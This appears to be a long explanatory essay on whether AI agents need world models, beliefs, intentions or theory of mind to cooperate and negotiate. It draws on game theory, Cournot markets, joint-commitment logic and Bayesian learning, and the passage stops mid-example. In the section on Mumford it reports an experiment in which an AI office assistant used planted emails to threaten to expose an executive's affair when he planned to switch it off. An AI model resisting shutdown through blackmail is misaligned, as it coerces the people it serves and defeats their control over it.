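# Do AI agents need predictive models of the world to cooperate, communicate and negotiate?

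## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In artificial intelligence research, cooperation means that several agents find ways to improve their joint welfare. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Many of these programs now run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to continue text and that engineers then apply to tasks. Researchers disagree about what such programs must have inside them to bargain, coordinate or make promises to one another successfully, and about which terms to use when explaining this behavior.

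The debate over whether an agent needs a model of the world predates today's AI agents. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out options before acting. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had come to the opposite view about machines, arguing that the world is its own best model and that explicit representations get in the way. The rise of deep learning revived Craik's idea, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, and the debate along with it. The question is more complicated for agents that deal with one another, because the world each agent faces includes the others.

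### One contract, described twice

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for supplier contracts, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Suppose a company that needs catering and a catering supplier each leave a contract to such an agent. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test, called ContractSim. The customer's agent has its company's budget and the smallest delivery the company can accept. The supplier's agent has information about ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The agents exchange messages until they agree or give up. If they agree, they carry out the contract over several weeks of payments and production.

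In terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, the negotiation might go like this. The customer's agent wants meals at a low price and offers 9 dollars per meal. The supplier's agent believes that vegetable prices are about to rise, wants to avoid a loss, and refuses. The customer's agent infers from the refusal that costs are higher than it had thought. It raises the offer to 11 dollars and asks in return for replacement meals in any week when a delivery fails. The supplier's agent decides that the promise is worth giving and accepts. Each agent then intends to keep its side of the bargain and expects the other to do the same.

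One can describe the negotiation without any of these words. Each agent is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a text containing the agent's instructions, its company's figures and all the messages so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Before the negotiation, a training procedure adjusted the parameters in small steps to reduce an error score. The supplier's network gives a high probability to a refusal if the last message contains "9 dollars", and to an acceptance if it contains "11 dollars" and a replacement clause. After each message, a fixed protocol returns a contract, a breakdown or another turn.

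Sajja and colleagues use this second vocabulary for their mathematics. They write an agent's conduct after the agreement as

π(action | observations so far, private information, contract, message history),

which is the probability of each action given the four things on the right of the bar. The contract itself becomes a restriction on conduct. It stands for all the pairs of such rules, one per agent, under which the agreed terms hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for failure. The formula contains no beliefs. It doesn't exclude them either, since it leaves open how the network gets from its inputs to its action.

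### Design and description

People in this debate often confuse two questions, but answering one does not necessarily answer the other. The design question is what an agent must contain to cooperate, and the description question is what a theorist must assume to predict and explain that cooperation.

Researchers can compare agents with a standard that assumes beliefs without showing that the agents have any. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between LLMs, in which the buyer had private information about demand and the seller did not. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a solution from game theory in which each side holds beliefs about what the other knows, revises them as offers come in, and does the best it can given those beliefs. Bargainers in this equilibrium would settle after 1.25 rounds on average,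 while the LLMs took 2.98. To calculate the equilibrium, Liang and Xu had to assume that the ideal bargainers had beliefs, but they did not have to show that the LLMs had any. The LLMs' prompts stated the payoffs and the initial probabilities but gave no instructions for updating the probabilities. The same comparison could be made with agents that looked up every offer in a table.

Conversely, an agent's network may hold a detailed model of the other side even when a theorist can predict the agent's offers well enough from the deadline alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is answering the description question when he recommends the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

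*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "mechanism design", which is building institutions or models that foster cooperation, and "reverse engineering", which is studying why cooperation emerges in an observed setting. The two distinctions match only roughly, because a researcher may have to examine the internals of two agents to find out why they cooperate, and those internals are evidence about design.

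"Need" could mean that a component is necessary or only that it is useful. A component is necessary if no agent could do the job without it, and useful if agents that have it do the job better or after less training. Training for good results may also produce a component that nobody asked for. If every successful purchasing agent turned out to have a model of its supplier, the reason could equally be that the job requires one or that the training method tends to produce one regardless. A single competent agent without such a model would show that the model isn't necessary, though it might still be useful.

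### Policies, losses and rewards

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action. In the catering case, the actions include sending messages as well as making payments and deliveries, so how an agent bargains is part of its policy. The rule can be a short list of instructions or a neural network with billions of parameters.

A loss function gives the number, called the loss, that training reduces by adjusting those parameters. In an LLM's first phase of training, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, shifts the parameter in that direction, and repeats this many times.

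Reward is a number that an agent receives after it acts and learns to increase, such as the profit on a completed contract. Learning from reward is called reinforcement learning, and it has two main forms. Model-free learning improves a policy directly from past rewards. After a thousand negotiations, for example, the agent becomes more likely to send the messages that tended to come before profitable contracts. In model-based learning, the agent learns to predict its environment, for instance how a supplier will reply to each possible offer, and then plans by using those predictions to compare offers before it sends one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls model-free learning retrospective, because it fits the policy to past data.

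The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is somewhat less clear for LLM agents. They are first trained to predict text, and engineers then commonly train them further with model-free methods. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this second phase typically uses the predictor only as a starting point for the policy, not to look ahead.

### World models, explicit and implicit

The term "world model" has no agreed meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes two overlapping senses in the literature. In the first, a world model is mainly a compact internal representation used to understand the present situation. In the second, it is mainly a tool for prediction, judged by how well it predicts how the situation will develop.

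The dispute over cooperation is about world models in the predictive sense, meaning representations that can be used to predict what happens next, given the present situation and an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state and reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, with a bound on the error, and proves that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned one. The action is essential to all of these definitions. An agent can use the prediction that a supplier will refuse 9 dollars and accept 11 to choose an offer, but the forecast that suppliers usually refuse the first offer cannot help the agent choose one.

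An explicit model is a separate component that designers build into the agent and that the agent consults. An implicit model can be recovered only from the agent's behaviour or from its network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. To look for an implicit model in the activations, researchers often train a function, called a probe, to compute some fact about the world from them. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might do the modelling itself.

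Researchers disagree about what counts as an implicit model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network has a model if it represents the current state of the world in a non-trivial way, even if it cannot simulate the effects of actions. But they do not infer a model from good performance alone. Their example is a program that correctly predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. The table would count as a model under Richens and colleagues' definition, because it gives the correct probability for every transition. The choice of definition can therefore decide whether a negotiator "has a world model", and a finding that it does is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

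### Beliefs, goals, intentions and theory of mind

A belief is what an agent takes to be true, and a goal is what it tries to bring about. An intention is a plan it has committed to. The difference between goals and intentions matters for contracts. The customer's agent may have the goal of saving money throughout, but once it intends to pay on Friday, it stops considering other uses for that money, and the supplier can buy ingredients counting on that payment.

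*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes coordinated intentions from cooperative ones. A single agent can have a coordinated intention by basing its own plan on information about what others intend, as when a supplier notices that a customer plans to order every Monday and stocks up on Sunday. A cooperative intention belongs to a group, and the group achieves the intended result only if all its members do their parts.

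Theory of mind is the ability to represent the beliefs, goals and intentions of others. These representations can be nested, as when a customer's agent believes that the supplier's agent overestimates the budget. A predictive model of a co-player (another agent in the same game) need not involve theory of mind. For example, a record of how often a supplier has accepted each price predicts its next answer without representing its beliefs. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) uses the word "understanding" broadly enough to cover prediction with or without theory of mind. In its usage, an agent understands another if it adequately takes the other's behaviour into account, and the prediction may be implicit in a strategy that evolution or model-free learning has fitted to the strategies around it.

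### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. The catering contract can also illustrate the game. Once the two agents have signed, each can cooperate (pay in full, deliver good food) or defect (pay late, cut corners), and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The table below shows the usual points, with the customer's first in each cell.

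| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Customer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Customer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the customer gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the customer gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The customer gets more points by defecting in either case, and the same holds for the supplier. Two agents who each choose what is best for themselves can therefore end up with 1 point each, when both would have got 3 by cooperating.

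Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. A player who switched alone to cooperation would get 0 points instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to defection would get 5 points instead of 3. Dafoe and colleagues observe that each strategy in a Nash equilibrium implicitly takes into account a correct prediction of the others' behaviour. But that prediction is part of the theorist's definition, and two programs that always defect satisfy the definition without predicting anything.

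When the game is repeated, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. *Tit-for-tat*, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Suppose that each round counts for a fraction δ as much as the one before, either because the players are impatient or because the game may end. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation then earns a total of 3/(1 − δ). Permanent defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). When δ is at least 2/3, steady cooperation earns at least as much as either alternative, and two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. But if the players know which round is the last and reason it through, they defect in that round, therefore in the one before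 it, and so on back to the first.

The payoffs also have to make steady cooperation more profitable than taking turns exploiting each other. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which uses the payoffs from political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, gives this condition as 5 + 0 < 2 × 3. Players who take turns average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. *Skill Issue* (2026) uses the same payoffs over ten rounds and lets LLMs exchange free-form messages before each choice, so that they can negotiate, promise and deceive.

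Tit-for-tat also shows how far an agent's design can differ from the way people describe it. It only has to store the co-player's last move, yet Dafoe and colleagues, following Axelrod, explain its success by describing it as nice, forgiving, provocable and clear. Its moves would be the same whether an evolutionary process produced it or a game theorist chose it after reading Axelrod, but they add that the understanding in it may be implicit in the first case and explicit in the second.

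In mixed-motive games like this one, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer 3 points each to 1 each, but each would most like to be the only one who defects. Chess is a game of pure conflict, while two people looking for each other in a crowd have purely common interests. Most situations lie in between, even very simple ones. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. The supply contract is mixed in two ways. The two companies both want a deal but disagree about the price, and after signing, both gain from the contract but each may be tempted to break it.

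### Three positions

Each of the following views can be a claim about design, description or both, and a researcher can hold one view about design and another about description without contradiction.

The intentional view is that agents can cooperate, communicate and negotiate only if they have beliefs, goals and intentions and can represent those of other agents. On this view, we can understand their cooperation only in these terms. The view draws on a tradition of research on multi-agent systems. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) describes reasoning about other agents' beliefs, goals and intentions as long central to that research.

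The predictive view is that an agent needs a world model that includes other agents, so that it can predict what they will do, whether or not the model's contents should be called beliefs or intentions. Meulemans and colleagues hold that the agent must also predict its own actions.

The learning view is that learning rules, loss functions and the data agents exchange are enough to produce and explain cooperation. A trained network may develop world models and representations of other minds, but on this view nobody has to build them in to get cooperation or assume them to explain it.

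## The case that cooperation among a few agents needs beliefs, goals and intentions

The intentional view is most plausible when the agents are few. A wheat farmer can sell at the market price without knowing anything about any other farmer, but a caterer with one large customer has to think about that customer. One can reconstruct the argument from small numbers to beliefs, goals and intentions in four steps, for which different authors supply the support:

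1. Among a few agents, each agent's choice changes what is best for the others.
2. Each agent therefore has to anticipate particular others, and an average will not do.
3. To anticipate them in new situations, it has to know what they want, believe and plan.
4. Loss functions and data flows do not state what anyone wants, believes or plans.

If all of this is true, an account of cooperation that mentions only loss functions and data flows leaves out the beliefs, goals and intentions that the agents need to cooperate.

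### Two firms and 119 firms

In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the classic model of competition among a few firms. Several firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. Suppose that every unit costs the same to make, and that the price starts at 12 above that cost and falls by 1 for each unit the firms produce. The margin (price minus unit cost) is then 12 minus total output. If a rival makes r units, a firm that makes q units earns q(12 − r − q), which is largest when q = (12 − r)/2. Each extra unit from the rival therefore lowers the firm's own best output by half a unit. With two firms, the Nash equilibrium is for each to make 4 units and earn 16.

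With N firms, the equilibrium margin is 12/(N + 1), which is 4 for two firms and 0.1 for 119. If one firm shut down and the others did not react, the margin would rise by 4 in the two-firm case and by 0.1 in the 119-firm case.

The two firms also face a prisoner's dilemma. If each made only 3 units, each would earn 18 instead of 16. But a firm that then raised its output to 4.5 would earn 20.25 and leave its rival with 13.5. (Cooperation here means cooperation between the firms, at their customers' expense.)

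The example supports the contrast between small and large groups less than it appears to. When one of the two firms shuts down, the other's best output rises from 4 to 6. When one of the 119 shuts down, the best output of any other firm rises from 0.1 to 0.15, if the rest don't change theirs. Both are increases of half, so although the sums at stake are smaller with 119 firms, each firm has just as much reason, in proportion, to react to a single rival. This happens because the market stays the same size as firms are added. If instead demand grows with the number of firms, N, so that the price depends on their average output, and each firm has an extra cost of q²/2, where q is its output, then a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's best output by 1/(N + 2). That is a quarter of a unit with two firms and 1/121 with 119.

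Mean-field models take this to the limit. The name comes from physics, where the average pull of all the particles replaces the separate pull of each neighbour. Dafoe and colleagues also compare the study of large populations to statistical physics. In a mean-field model, each agent responds only to the population's average behaviour, or to the distribution of behaviour across it, and no single agent can change either. The modeller looks for an average that stays the same when every agent responds to it. In the growing market, a firm that faces an average output of m does best to make 12 − m, so when the average is 6, every firm makes 6 and the average does not change. No firm needs to know anything about any particular other firm.

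Averages may not be enough even in a large population. Thousands of caterers may compete for a contract, but once a customer signs with one, any late deliveries will come from that caterer.

### Anticipating one particular rival

Baumann (2022) argues in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that an agent has to predict how others will behave to know which of its own actions will lead them to cooperate. Most reinforcement learners quickly learn the immediate gain from defecting but are bad at predicting a co-player's later retaliation, because that effect is indirect and most methods ignore that the co-player is changing its policy in response.

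Yet a firm can respond well to a particular rival without any beliefs about the rival's mind. Suppose Cournot's two firms take turns, each choosing the most profitable output given the other's last output. The first firm starts alone and makes 6 units. The second answers with 3, the first with 4.5, the second with 3.75, and so on, with each step halving the distance to 4. Each firm needs only a formula and the other's last output, and a Q-learning program, which learns from past profits, would not need the formula.

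The rule does not always work. Suppose three firms all move at once and start at 2 units each. Each firm sees its rivals make 4 units in total, so it makes 4. It then sees them make 8, so it goes back to 2. Each firm's output alternates between 2 and 4 forever and never reaches the equilibrium of 3. But the firms don't need beliefs to reach it. If each moved only halfway towards its best output each time, they would all get to 3 in one step.

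The two firms in the first example end up at 4 units each, which is the outcome without cooperation, as a defender of the intentional view could point out. But an equally simple rule can sustain cooperation. If each firm starts at 3 units and copies the other's last output, as in tit-for-tat, both keep earning 18.

The argument has more force in its third step, which is about new situations. Suppose a firm makes 3 units and sees its rival make 3 as well. The rival may be cooperating, which here means choosing the output that maximises the two firms' joint profit. Or it may care only about its own profit and have a unit cost that is higher by 3, in which case its best output is (9 − 3)/2, also 3. Both explanations fit the record so far. But if the firm now makes 4 units, the cooperative rival will cut back to 2 and the selfish one to 2.5. To predict the rival's response, the firm has to know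 what the rival wants and what its costs are. The firm could also make 4 units and watch, so it needs this knowledge only where a trial costs too much or there is no second chance, as with a merger or a treaty.

Baumann shows how such a goal can enter a calculation. Each agent maximises its own return plus α times the other's, where α ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully cooperative one. Two Cournot firms with equal costs and the same α would each make 12/(3 + α) units, which is 4 when α is 0 and 3 when α is 1. Each agent starts with a probability for every value the other's α might have, revises these probabilities after each action it observes, and sets its own α to match its estimate of the other's. Baumann describes this as a generalisation of tit-for-tat and leaves experiments to later work. One can describe the estimate as a belief about what another agent wants or as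 a number computed from data, so the proposal suits the predictive view just as well.

### What there is to understand about another agent

Dafoe and colleagues give the best support for the third step. They write that, in principle, an agent that understands another's strategy well enough knows all it needs to find and sustain cooperation. In practice, it can rarely work out the strategy from behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and the other agent may have reason to mislead. Even in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy must specify a move for each of the 1,023 sequences of moves the co-player might have made so far. There are 2^1,023 such strategies, and playing the game once reveals ten of the 1,023 moves. It therefore often helps agents to understand what causes the other agent's behaviour.

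They divide what an agent may have to understand into the world, behaviour, preferences and recursive beliefs. An agent understands the world if it can predict the consequences of its actions. Other agents complicate this because they may know things it doesn't. For example, an investor and an entrepreneur may each be too unsure of a venture to put money into it, even though their combined information would show that it is worth doing.

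An agent's understanding of behaviour can be more or less theoretical. At one extreme, a sports team trains until its members coordinate by habit. At the other, agents use reasoning to work out a form of cooperation that nobody has tried. Dafoe and colleagues think that starting to cooperate often takes more theoretical understanding than continuing, because agents have not yet learned from experience that the new arrangement is beneficial and stable.

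The example for preferences is a game between two researchers who are choosing what to work on. The first is happy with either of two problems as long as they work together. The second prefers problem C whatever the first does. Given the payoffs in the game, the first researcher should choose C only if the probability that the second will do so is at least 0.52. If the first researcher knows the second's preferences, he can be certain that the second will choose C, but otherwise he may pick the other problem, and both lose.

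People can follow at least seven levels of recursive beliefs (beliefs about beliefs), according to an experiment that Dafoe and colleagues cite. More levels are not always better for cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, reasoning backward from the last round leads players to defect in every round. This reasoning works only if each player knows the length, knows that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, the reasoning cannot reach the first round, and cooperation can survive.

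None of this shows that agents have to represent one another's minds. "Often do well" is a claim about usefulness, not necessity, and Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly enough to include implicit prediction. Two agents that learned to cooperate through model-free learning would satisfy their account without having any explicit beliefs about each other.

### What a commitment adds to a prediction

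The argument so far has been about what others want and believe. In a separate literature on intentions, philosophers and computer scientists try to explain what acting together involves beyond each party predicting the other correctly.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a house that needs painting. Ana has noticed that Ben paints for a few hours every Saturday, and Ben has noticed that Ana paints on Sundays, so each can plan around the other. But if Ben hurts his back, he has no particular reason to tell Ana. She will discover on Sunday that her prediction was wrong and make a new one. If they instead intend to paint the house together, Ben will tell her. They will also agree on a colour before either buys paint, and Ana will hold the ladder if Ben can't manage it alone.

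The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this shared cooperative activity. According to *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003), the partners in such an activity respond to each other and are committed both to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it. Bratman's more recent version, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), builds the shared intention out of individuals' plans. Ana and Ben each intend that the two of them paint the house. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, and through detailed plans that fit together. Each will keep the intention as long as the other does, and drop it otherwise. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

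In this theory an intention works like a partial plan. Once Ana has decided to paint with Ben in June, she has to work out how, she rules out a holiday in the same weeks, and she doesn't reconsider without new information. Because her intention includes Ben's part, the ordinary requirement that her plans be consistent and complete also gives her a reason to help him and not get in his way.

Bratman argues that these conditions are enough for acting together, but allows that other psychological mechanisms might also make this possible. He calls this approach a "strategy of sufficiency". He also leaves out obligation, arguing that members of a string quartet could play together beautifully while each insisted that they owed the others nothing. Other accounts make obligation central. According to the one in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, partners who have made a joint commitment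 are entitled to rebuke each other for not doing their part.

Computer scientists turned the idea of commitment into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specified how committed an agent is by stating the conditions under which it may drop a goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use, an agent is committed to a goal p if

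- it believes that p is not yet true,
- it wants p to become true at some point, and
- it goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p never will be, or that its reason for wanting p has gone.

An intention is then a commitment to have done an action while believing throughout that one was doing it.

Their main example shows why two such commitments do not make a joint one. Driver A is leading driver B until B recognises the way home. Each intends to do this as long as the other does, and both know it. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also break up because of a misunderstanding. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

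Levesque and colleagues solve the problem in the convoy example by changing the conditions under which a partner may give up. A partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible drops it but takes on a new goal of making the discovery known to both. Until both know the goal's status, neither may quit merely because it suspects the other has quit. They derive from this that partners will communicate, and when. They suggest it also explains why contracts usually have concrete deliverables, because a party has to be able to show that it has done its part. In the catering contract, a supplier with a broken oven would owe its customer a message about the problem as well as the meals.

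In *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus describe a group's plan in terms of individual intentions and mutual beliefs, without positing a group mind. They distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. If Ana and Ben cook dinner together, Ana intends to make the sauce and intends that Ben's fish turn out well. The second intention commits her to leaving him the pan he needs, though not to cooking the fish herself.

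A treaty shows what commitment adds and where these theories require too much. Suppose two states agree to keep no more than a hundred missiles each, and clouds hide one state's bases from the other's satellites for a month. If the second state relies only on prediction, its forecast becomes less certain each day, and it eventually starts building more missiles to be safe. If the two are jointly committed, the second state doesn't abandon the limit on suspicion alone, and the first tells the second if it can no longer comply.

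But Levesque and colleagues point out that any suspicion between the parties, even one side's belief that the other thinks it is suspicious, rules out a joint commitment. They conclude that such a treaty will not be robust in difficult situations. By this standard, two states that insist on inspections because they distrust each other have no joint commitment. Inspections can still keep a treaty working, since they make cheating visible and therefore less attractive, and each side can then predict that the other will comply. Commitment makes an agreement more robust, but the example doesn't show that agreement requires it.

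An engineer could also program the convoy's signalling as fixed rules, such as flashing the lights before stopping and waiting for an answer before driving on. The program would behave as the theory predicts, and no one would have to decide whether it has intentions. But the rules would cover only the cases the engineer had thought of. An agent that worked out what to signal from its commitment to the joint goal could also handle other cases, which is again an argument that commitment is useful in new situations.

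### Cooperation without goals

The fourth step, that loss functions and data flows do not describe what anyone wants, believes or plans, has the least support in the literature. The closest support is a definition in Kuipers's *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), which describes cooperation as a relationship among agents that each have their own goals and have to resolve conflicts between individual and collective goals. By this definition, the protocols that route data across the internet do not cooperate, although engineers sometimes say they do. Each node keeps a table of the nodes it can reach, and the protocol uses these tables to choose a path for each packet. Kuipers calls the similarities to cooperation "undeniable" but does not count the nodes as agents, because they have too little internal state and too little freedom to decide.

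On this definition, cooperation needs goals by definition. It also needs a world model, because Kuipers defines an agent as having an internal representation of its environment. An engineer can't learn from these definitions whether two programs without goals could divide a market, keep a contract or stay within a missile limit. If they could, Kuipers would have to call it something other than cooperation, but the programs' owners would gain just as much.

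Under Dafoe and colleagues' definition, players cooperate when their actions leave them all better off than another available combination of actions would have. Somebody must benefit, but the machine choosing the actions does not need goals of its own. Two firms that use a spreadsheet to set how much they produce can cooperate in this sense, because the profits go to their owners.

Whether road traffic counts as cooperation depends on the definition. Levesque and colleagues say that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, even though drivers coordinate by signs and rules. Kuipers does count it as cooperation when drivers who have never met keep to the correct side of the road. Both are describing the same drivers, who have the same goals. Kuipers's definition does highlight a real difference between the nodes of a network, which all follow a protocol that somebody designed for a single purpose,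 and a customer and a supplier, who have a conflict to settle. But that difference concerns whose interests are at stake, and it leaves open what internal states the parties need.

The fourth step is partly right as a statement about language. Two negotiating agents may be trained with the same loss function, and then one company may tell its agent to close a deal while another tells its agent to delay. You can't tell the two agents apart from the loss function, but you can from their instructions, which are part of the data that flows into the network. A reward function comes closer still to stating a goal, and Dafoe and colleagues list "reward function" as another name for an agent's preferences.

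This step concerns description, while the earlier ones concern design, which leaves another gap in the argument. Even if loss functions contain no statements about goals, training with one might still produce an agent that takes the goals of others into account.

### Two defences from 2026

The mathematician David Mumford applies the intentional view to AI agents in offices. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) argues that an agent needs a theory of mind to work with colleagues, and that its plans with them have to be mutual. Children take years to learn this, moving from playing side by side to playing cooperatively. Mumford thinks an AI assistant would likewise have to start as an apprentice and learn about its co-workers' jobs and personalities.

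Mumford cites as evidence two experiments that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own models. In one, an AI running an office vending machine received a joking request for a cube of tungsten, ordered a whole supply and ran out of money when the cubes didn't sell. In the other, an AI office assistant learned from planted emails that the chief executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it when he announced that he would switch the assistant off. The vending machine's AI may have failed to see that the request was a joke, though a better sales forecast would also have prevented the loss. The office assistant, by contrast, had the understanding of another mind that Mumford asks for. It could blackmail the executive only because it had worked out what he wanted to hide.

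Mumford also doubts that deep learning is the right way to form plans, and suggests that JEPA, an architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, might be. JEPA compresses what it observes into a short code and learns to predict how the code will change after an action, which makes it an explicit world model. But Mumford's alternative is also trained with a loss function, which measures the error in its predictions.

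The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton make a more cautious case in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning. More sophisticated agents also have capacities such as theory of mind and joint planning. Unlike Mumford, they think most modern AI agents already have components for planning.

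An agent can infer what others believe and prefer from their choices, but those choices usually fit many different combinations of beliefs and preferences. The Cournot rival that produced 3 units, for example, could be cooperating or could have high costs. Chai and Railton acknowledge this problem but still argue for modelling other minds, because people face it too and still model one another well enough to communicate, make agreements and share conventions. They expect misunderstandings between humans and AI agents to be more common, because the two don't have similar bodies or a common evolutionary history to guide their guesses.

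This explains how agents that model other minds can reach agreements, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reaching them. Chai and Railton cite a growing body of research in which AI agents learned to coordinate, share resources and solve some collective problems without pre-programmed social norms. They also report that researchers disagree about whether large models have any theory of mind, since some attribute the models' success on theory-of-mind tests to spurious correlations. If the sceptics are right, any cooperation between such models happens without theory of mind.

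## The case for a predictive model that includes the other agents and oneself

On the predictive view, an agent needs only forecasts of behaviour, but these must stay accurate when the other agents are forecasting too. Meulemans and colleagues begin their case for this view with a weakness in model-free learning.

### Learning from a past that no longer holds

Model-free learning goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which an agent does more of what worked and less of what didn't. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this works well only while the environment stays the same. When an agent faces other learners, its environment doesn't stay the same, because they change as it learns.

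Suppose the customer in the catering contract starts paying late, and the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For ten weeks the supplier keeps delivering good food, so the customer earns 5 points a week instead of 3, and model-free training reinforces late payment. But the supplier, which earns 0 points a week during this time, is learning too. From week 11 it cuts corners, and both earn 1 point a week. Over 100 weeks the customer collects 50 + 90 = 140 points, while steady cooperation would have brought 300. The data from the first ten weeks were accurate, but the supplier had changed its behavior by week 11.

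Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents learning among other learners have to learn prospectively, which means improving their policies against a predicted future. Some existing methods, called learning-aware, do this partly by estimating how an agent's actions will change what a co-player learns. But they often assume that the co-player isn't doing the same, so when two agents use such a method, each is wrong about the other.

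The catering example shows that prediction can help an agent, but it doesn't show that cooperation requires prediction. A customer programmed with tit-for-tat would also have collected 300 points from a supplier willing to cooperate, without predicting anything. However, someone would have had to choose tit-for-tat for that customer, and the argument is about agents that have to find a good policy themselves while the other agents are still changing.

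### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

An agent can use the Bayesian approach to predict a co-player whose behaviour keeps changing. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete rule that gives a probability for the co-player's next move after any history. The rule may describe a co-player that learns. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight. After each move, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that move, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

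If the true rule is on the list with a positive weight, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even if the co-player keeps changing its behavior forever. The expected error, summed over the whole future, is also limited. If the true rule had a prior weight of 1/1,000, the sum is at most about 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. They assumed that these beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Under this assumption, the players eventually predict one another accurately, and their play comes close to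 a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

This result concerns prediction and stability and does not show that players will cooperate. Permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and two players who correctly expect it from each other will keep defecting. The infinite horizon also matters. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not guarantee approximate Nash play in long but finite games.

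The grain of truth condition is hard to meet. From 1997 on, the economist John Nachbar argued that in some games it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies rational players with those beliefs would use. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Whenever one side of the penny looks even slightly better, a rational player chooses that side with certainty instead of at random, so both players are wrong about each other.

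Foster and Young's own theorem does not depend on the players being Bayesian. In their version of the game, the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. If A expects tails from B, A plays tails for certain. If B predicts this, B plays heads, and A's prediction turns out to be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when the two options are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, the following has to hold exactly:

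0.127 × u(buy a cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink a coke) + 0.873 × u(buy a shake)

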